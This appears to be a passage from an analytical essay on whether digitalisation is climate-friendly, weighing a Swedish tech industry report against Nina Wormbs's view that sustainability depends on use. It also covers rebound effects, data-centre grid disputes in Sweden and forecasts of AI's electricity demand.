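The technology industry replies that its own footprint matters less than the emissions it helps others avoid. *Hållbar tech & Tech för klimatet*, published in June 2022 by the Swedish trade association TechSverige, makes this argument. It estimates that 5G, connected sensors and AI could cut global emissions by up to 15 per cent, and contribute indirectly to a further 35 per cent by influencing decisions and changing whole systems. The figures come from Exponential Roadmap, an initiative whose members include several large global companies.

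Even the smaller figure is about ten times the 1.4 per cent of global emissions that Malmodin and colleagues attribute to the digital sector. If one tonne of emissions from servers really prevents ten tonnes elsewhere, limiting the use of servers would increase total emissions. TechSverige therefore argues that net emissions can fall even while the industry's own emissions rise.

At Skoghall, a Swedish mill that makes packaging material, the software company Prototyp and its partners used data from many sensors to find which parts of the plant were working too hard or at the wrong intervals. They estimate that the mill could save 25 to 50 gigawatt-hours a year, or 3 to 5 per cent of its consumption. This is a strong example for the claim that digitalisation is green because a mill that wastes less energy has no obvious reason to make proportionally more cardboard, although lower costs might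 encourage some extra production.

Other cases are harder to credit to digital technology. The engineering consultancy Sweco has a tool that attaches emissions data to a 3D model of a building so designers can compare materials. TechSverige says that choosing timber instead of steel for certain parts may cut the climate impact of those parts by about 70 per cent. Most of that saving comes from the timber, and the tool contributes to it only where the designers would otherwise have chosen steel.

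The 15 per cent figure has a similar problem. In different passages TechSverige attributes it to 5G alone, to 5G together with sensors and AI, and to the digitalisation of other sectors in general. One of its sources is Ericsson, which sells 5G equipment. The figure is also a potential, and such potentials have a poor record. Hilty (2019) recalls in *Dematerialisierung durch Digitalisierung* that people were already hoping twenty years earlier that digital technology would let them meet their needs with less material and energy. He thinks this is still possible in theory but finds hardly any progress in practice.

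The studies that Andersson and colleagues survey find that the indirect effects of digitalisation could reduce total carbon dioxide emissions by between 1 and 22 per cent, depending on method, scope and time horizon. One of the highest estimates is 20 per cent by 2030, which GeSI, an industry-backed sustainability initiative, made in 2015. Critics including Freitag and colleagues consider it too optimistic. A study that Google commissioned and published in 2023 used 18 case studies and concluded that digitalisation can substantially reduce emissions and energy use in transport, buildings, manufacturing and agriculture.

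The formula shows how much rebound it would take to overturn the industry's case. Suppose digitalisation could save 15 per cent of global emissions before rebound. If the sector's own emissions are 1.4 per cent, there is a net saving unless rebound exceeds about 91 per cent. If they are 3.9 per cent, the highest estimate from Freitag and colleagues, the limit is 74 per cent. So rebound would have to be very large to cancel the benefit, if the potential saving is real. But if the potential is only 1 per cent, the sector's own emissions exceed it before any rebound. This comparison is rough, since the lowest estimates may cover only a few uses of the technology. Still, it suggests that the size of the original saving matters at least as much as the rebound, and Wormbs says much less about it.

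### How to assess the net effect

Andersson and colleagues set out a framework for calculating how digitalisation affects energy use. Direct effects come from making, running and discarding the equipment, and these always increase energy use. Indirect effects include efficiency gains, the replacement of physical goods and journeys, and rebound. Systemic effects emerge over a longer period, such as when self-driving vehicles change where people live and how they travel. Effects further removed from the equipment are harder to measure and may be larger.

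Working from home shows why the net effect is hard to calculate. It cuts commuting but increases private journeys somewhat, and in the long run people may move further from work. Computers and networks use a little more electricity, and homes use more energy, while the office uses less only to the extent that the employer can turn things off. Estimating the net effect requires an assumption about what employees would otherwise have done. The framework also has to account for activities that replace very little, such as Bitcoin. A rebound calculation misses most of their energy use because no saving was expected from them. Wormbs compares Bitcoin's electricity use with that of Finland or the Netherlands, and Andersson and colleagues put cryptocurrency mining at 100 to 140 terawatt-hours in 2021.

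They conclude that the net effect is very hard to establish with any certainty, and cite a 2016 review by Horner and colleagues that reached the same view. Yet they are certain that digitalisation will increase. This certainty is striking when the net effect is unknown, and it resembles Wormbs's digital imperative.

### Sustainability as a matter of use

Wormbs concludes that sustainability depends on how people produce, use and scrap a technology, and is not an intrinsic quality of the technology. Her example is a computer that stays in its box. Its manufacture has already caused emissions, but it does nothing useful. For her, sustainability concerns how people manage the earth and its resources without limiting their children's possibilities.

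Wormbs's thesis rules out calling digitalisation green by definition, so a public authority cannot count a new digital service as an environmental measure just because it replaces paper. But she also says that digital technology provides no more sustainability than analogue technology does, so the paper form is not green by definition either. Her thesis allows that particular digital uses save energy, and the Skoghall mill may well be one. Helena Nordin, head of sustainability at the IT company Advania, takes almost the same position in an interview in TechSverige's report. She says that sustainability does not follow automatically from digitalisation and that digital solutions may merely accelerate mass consumption.

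The effect of reusing a computer therefore depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. TechSverige cites calculations that reusing a laptop avoids 280 kg of carbon dioxide on average, compared with buying a new one, and that 95 per cent of the saving comes from not making a new product. That holds if the buyer would otherwise have bought a new laptop. TechSverige also welcomes the second-hand market because it gives people with little money access to modern technology. This is a good social reason for reuse, but those buyers might otherwise have had no laptop, in which case the emissions saving largely disappears.

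Wormbs goes further and argues that people now pursue new technology partly to save themselves from climate change, and that this pursuit adds to the overuse of resources. She calls this a provocative paradox in the Swedish text. The claim does not follow from her thesis about intrinsic qualities. It is about net resource use, and would be false if the savings elsewhere were as large as TechSverige expects. She has good evidence that the pursuit uses resources, but no estimate of the net effect.

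### Making the footprint visible

Wormbs's recommendations are few and general. She wants people to recognise that digital technology is material and to keep all aspects of it within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the earth's natural systems can bear. Her most specific advice is to keep phones longer. Her closing appeal is to *synliggöra* (make visible) digitalisation and its material footprint. The English version has "raise awareness", which suggests an information campaign, but making something visible could also mean requiring companies to publish their energy use. She expects demands for transparency to grow, but she proposes no law, tax or target and does not say who should act.

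Andersson and colleagues think every new digital project, from data centres to shared public systems, should soon require a calculation of its environmental effects, made early enough to plan for uses such as heating homes with waste heat. TechSverige wants the government to make producers of small electronics report what they collect and tell customers how to return devices and erase their data. Advice on erasing data would address a problem Wormbs mentions. She thinks some people keep old phones in the wardrobe for fear that undeleted secrets will fall into the wrong hands.

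Publishing footprints would help with calculations that fail for lack of data. It would do less about rebound, which arises because something has become cheaper or easier, since publishing a footprint does not change the price. Wormbs probably does not think that information is enough. KTH lists a 2017 newspaper article of hers called "Det räcker inte med kunskap i klimatdramat" ("Knowledge is not enough in the climate drama").

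The list also includes "The challenge of abstaining in a culture of action points", a 2024 article in the journal *npj Climate Action* that she wrote with Elina Eriksson, Maria Wolrath Söderberg and M. Dahlin. The title does not mention technology, but the difficulty of abstaining also applies to buying devices. A company can announce that it has installed efficient servers, but it has little to announce if it decides to do without a new system. Abstaining avoids direct rebound, because nothing becomes cheaper to use, but not indirect rebound, because someone who decides against a new phone can spend the money on something else.

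## AI's demand for computing and electricity

Wormbs has written almost nothing about the electricity that AI uses. In her one sentence on AI in the main text of the 2022 essay, she discusses it as a promise and doesn't mention the machines that run it. She calls AI the latest of the visions of the future that digital technology inspires in politicians, business leaders and citizens, a concept that people now use to support almost every idea about tomorrow. The verb in the English version is "prop up", which makes these ideas sound shakier than the Swedish *understödja* (support) does. Wormbs then asks how this came about and answers with the history of the idea of progress.

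Wormbs refers to the historian Gabrielle Hecht, who has followed the hunt for minerals, mainly in Africa, and found old colonial patterns repeating themselves. An endnote to this passage cites *Atlas of AI* (2021), in which the researcher Kate Crawford treats AI as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy and labour. Wormbs does not discuss the book, but the citation suggests that she sees AI as part of the same demand for minerals, without indicating how large a part.

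Four years earlier, she had written about AI at more length in a chapter for *Livet med AI*, a collection from the Swedish research foundation Stiftelsen för strategisk forskning. She said there that everyone was talking about AI but nobody knew what more of it would mean. She compared it with nuclear power and space technology, which had seemed so revolutionary that people spoke of an atomic age and a space age. In 1958 Ford sketched the Nucleon, a car with a small reactor at the back. It never went on sale, but many countries did adopt nuclear power, and people now use satellites every day. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, though it doesn't show which ones will fail. In an example that anticipates the later essay, she observed that most space films showed clean, gleaming technology until *Alien* (1979) showed a future where the machinery behind the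 scenes was dirty and dripped with oil.

Wormbs does not appear to have published a detailed account of AI's energy use. Her KTH publication list, which runs to December 2025, has no title on the subject. She has taught on KTH's course *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainable Development*, whose description lists "escalating energy and resource demand" among AI's problems. The description also includes the question of whether Sweden can lead the world in AI and lead on climate at the same time. The implied answer, that AI can promote or reduce sustainability depending on how people use it, is very close to her own thesis. But the description has no named author, so it is not evidence of what she thinks.

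Victor Galaz, a programme director at the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, has written a book on AI and the planet because he found the existing discussion "highly simplistic". He complains in the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025) that the discussion left out power, politics and the complexity of the living planet.

### Server halls in the north

Wormbs comes nearest to AI's electricity in a passage on data centres in northern Sweden. She draws on the anthropologist Asta Vonderau, who has studied how metaphors for digital technology interact with a place's idea of itself. A cold region can seem the natural home for servers, and Norrbotten can market its climate and its electricity as natural advantages when it competes for investment. Wormbs adds a historical reason for the enthusiasm. Southern Sweden has mostly taken resources from the north, and local politicians now see a chance for the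 region to benefit directly from its own power and its cold air. (She calls the climate cold "so far".)

A server hall is a large building with a site and a power line, so it should be harder to think of as weightless than "the cloud". Wormbs says it remains to be seen whether these halls will lead to a "re-materialisation" of the digital, so that people also discuss it in terms of resources, energy and jobs.

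By 2026 people in Sweden were discussing data centres as an energy issue, but the best-known disputes were further south. Julia Velkova, a professor of media and culture at Linköping University who leads the research project Megabytes vs megawatts, describes them in an interview with Linköping University (2026). Amazon's data centres are the largest electricity consumer in the municipality of Katrineholm, and the company has reserved a quarter of the grid's capacity there without knowing whether it will need it all. In Malmö, the bakery Pågen had to move a planned expansion a few years ago because Microsoft was setting up nearby. In Norway, a new data centre for TikTok blocked the expansion of the Nammo ammunition factory, which wanted to produce more because of the war in Ukraine.

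A shortage of electricity elsewhere made digital technology more visible than the north's abundant supply did. This fits Wormbs's comparison of digital technology with electricity, since people start to notice the power station, or at least the cable, when somebody cannot get connected.

These disputes are about capacity, the most power a grid can deliver at one moment, rather than consumption, the energy customers use over time. Capacity that a company reserves but leaves idle adds nothing to its energy consumption or emissions, but it still prevents the bakery from expanding. A life-cycle assessment of the data centre would not show this problem. Velkova similarly says that sustainability is about everyone's access to energy as well as calculating carbon emissions.

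She asks whether electricity should go to hospitals or to generating AI images. The question is effective, but her cases involve a bakery and an ammunition factory. Data centres also store files and run ordinary online services, and the cases do not show how much of the reserved capacity is for AI. The rule for allocating capacity is also part of the problem. Velkova describes it as "first come, first served", with no regard to the benefit to society, and data centres often get capacity first because companies can plan them quickly. Under this rule, a battery factory that reserved a quarter of Katrineholm's grid would also leave its neighbours waiting.

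Velkova's material from the north offers less support for the local politicians' hopes. Her 2024 slides, *Making Liveable relations with AI and the Cloud*, describe a wind farm in Ragunda, in the northern county of Jämtland, where turbines 220 metres tall produce electricity for Google. The Sami community of Jijnjevaerie herds reindeer in the area. One local resident remembered the developers as people in suits who promised great things. Velkova also describes court disputes and losses, a changed landscape and new noise. She calls this a form of coloniality. The case resembles Wormbs's account of the north's past, because an outside company is again using the region's resources. It also shows that fossil-free electricity takes up land, which carbon dioxide figures do not measure.

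Velkova applies the term "infrastructural gentrification" to towns such as Malmö, Eskilstuna and Gävle, by analogy with richer newcomers who push residents out of a neighbourhood. She says she opposes the present form and scale of digitalisation, not digitalisation itself. She wants data centres' energy agreements to fall under Sweden's principle of public access to official documents, and wants planners to treat the centres as electricity-intensive infrastructure instead of ordinary buildings. She also wants politicians to decide which activities should come first. Making the agreements public would be one way to make digitalisation's footprint visible, as Wormbs wants. Ranking activities goes well beyond Wormbs's essay, because it would mean refusing power to some companies. It would also break with the digital imperative, since it could limit how much a country digitalises.

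Anna Furberg, a researcher at KTH, is more positive about Sweden as a location. Digital Futures, a research centre she belongs to, summarises a June 2026 interview with her in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* about growing public resistance to AI data centres in the United States. The article lists Sweden's advantages as its cool climate, the chance to reuse waste heat and a stable grid. This is consistent with Velkova's account, since an operator can keep a grid stable partly by refusing customers it cannot supply. Furberg thinks AI's overall effect on the environment depends on how it is used, as Wormbs also says of technology in general.

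### A small share of the world's electricity

Data centres look much less important in global statistics than they do in Katrineholm. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, written early in the boom, put their share of the world's electricity at 1 to 1.5 per cent, citing the International Energy Agency. Ericsson's more recent estimate of 315 terawatt-hours for 2024 is also roughly 1 per cent. But data centres use more than half of the electricity in Dublin, according to Digital Futures' *How AI affects the energy demand of a Google search*, which reports on interviews with Furberg in August 2025. Companies build data centres in clusters, so they can overload a local grid even though their global share is small.

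AI's share is harder to establish because data centres also handle e-mail, streaming and storage. Data centres' electricity use rose by 92 terawatt-hours between 2020 and 2024. If AI had used no electricity in 2020 and caused all of that increase, it would have accounted for about 29 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024, or 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. The true figure could be lower, because other services also grew, or higher, because AI already used some electricity in 2020.

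Wormbs's reasoning about efficient engines and lamps can be applied to AI, although she has not done so herself. AI's electricity use is the energy that each task needs multiplied by the number of tasks. Efficiency reduces the first number, and the total still rises if the second grows faster. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that AI's technical efficiency quadruples roughly each year. Suppose, then, that AI uses 92 terawatt-hours in one year and needs only a quarter as much energy per task in the next:

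- If people give it three times as many tasks, it uses 69 terawatt-hours, a quarter less than before.
- If they give it four times as many, it uses 92 again.
- If they give it five times as many, it uses 115, a quarter more than before.

A fivefold increase in one year would be extraordinary for driving or lighting, but it is less surprising for a new technology that companies are building into products people already use. As with network traffic, only part of that growth would count as rebound.

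The example also assumes that tasks stay the same. Efficiency usually refers to compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. If a newer model does four times as much computing for each answer, a fourfold gain in efficiency leaves the energy per answer unchanged. Training adds to demand. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Data centres’ insatiable demand for electricity will change the entire energy sector* (2025), language models have to train to improve, and they do so on servers in data centres. This electricity use depends on how many models companies train and how large they are, so even a perfect count of users' questions would leave it out.

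### Forecasts that have failed before

Amory Lovins, an American specialist in energy efficiency, thinks the expected surge in demand may not come. He calls AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain", because AI's performance is disputed, trust in it is limited and nobody can predict how widely people will adopt it. He warns that speculation could lead to a "12-figure overbuild", in which investors would waste at least a hundred billion dollars on data centres and power supplies. He points to 1999, when the US coal industry was already making claims about how much electricity information technology would need.

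The record up to 2020 mostly supports him. The digital sector's electricity use stayed almost level while data traffic grew rapidly, and the projection that Wormbs cites was far too high for data centres.

His figure for efficiency also shows why forecasting is difficult. If efficiency quadruples every year for five years and use grows 4.5-fold a year, electricity consumption ends up 80 per cent higher. If use grows 3.5-fold a year, consumption falls by almost half. A forecaster would have to know the growth in use very precisely to predict even whether consumption will rise or fall. This uncertainty is no reason for either comfort or alarm, because a low forecast can be wrong as easily as a high one.

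Recent figures support Lovins less than the older ones do. Estimates by Masanet and colleagues for 2018 and by Ericsson for 2020 and 2024 come from different studies, but together they suggest that data centres' electricity use grew by about 4 per cent a year up to 2020 and about 9 per cent a year after that. Efficiency gains did not keep consumption level this time. Companies also kept building after Lovins's warning in May 2025. That November, Norwegian SciTech News reported that Microsoft was spending 7.3 billion dollars on two facilities at one site in Wisconsin and expected the first, Fairwater, to be the world's most powerful AI data centre.

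Construction on this scale reflects Microsoft's expectations, and Lovins's complaint is that such expectations may be wrong. Ericsson's forecast is fairly modest. It expects the whole digital sector's annual electricity use to grow by not much more in the six years to 2030 than data centres' use alone grew in the previous four. For that to happen, either data centres must grow more slowly or devices and networks must use less electricity. How fully the industry uses its new data centres will be a better sign of overbuilding than how many it opens.

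Wormbs's own argument about forecasts complicates Lovins's. In her chapter for Stiftelsen för strategisk forskning, she writes that talk about the future helps to create it, because people act on forecasts they believe. Moore's law began as an observation and became a target for the chip industry. She also mentions that forecasts of energy resources steer investment towards the technology for finding and extracting them. Something similar could happen with AI. If power companies build for the huge demand they expect, the extra supply may make it cheaper to run data centres that would otherwise not have been worth building. A forecast that was initially too high could then partly come true. Lovins wants markets to place the financial risk on those who stand to benefit, which would at least make it expensive to act on an exaggerated forecast.

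If he is right about the overbuilding, the world will use less electricity than the industry expects, but companies will still have made the servers and poured the concrete. A half-empty data centre would then be like Wormbs's computer that stays in its box. Velkova fears that Sweden could live longer with the ruins of the digital expansion than with its benefits. In Katrineholm, no one else will have been able to use any capacity that Amazon reserved but turns out not to need.
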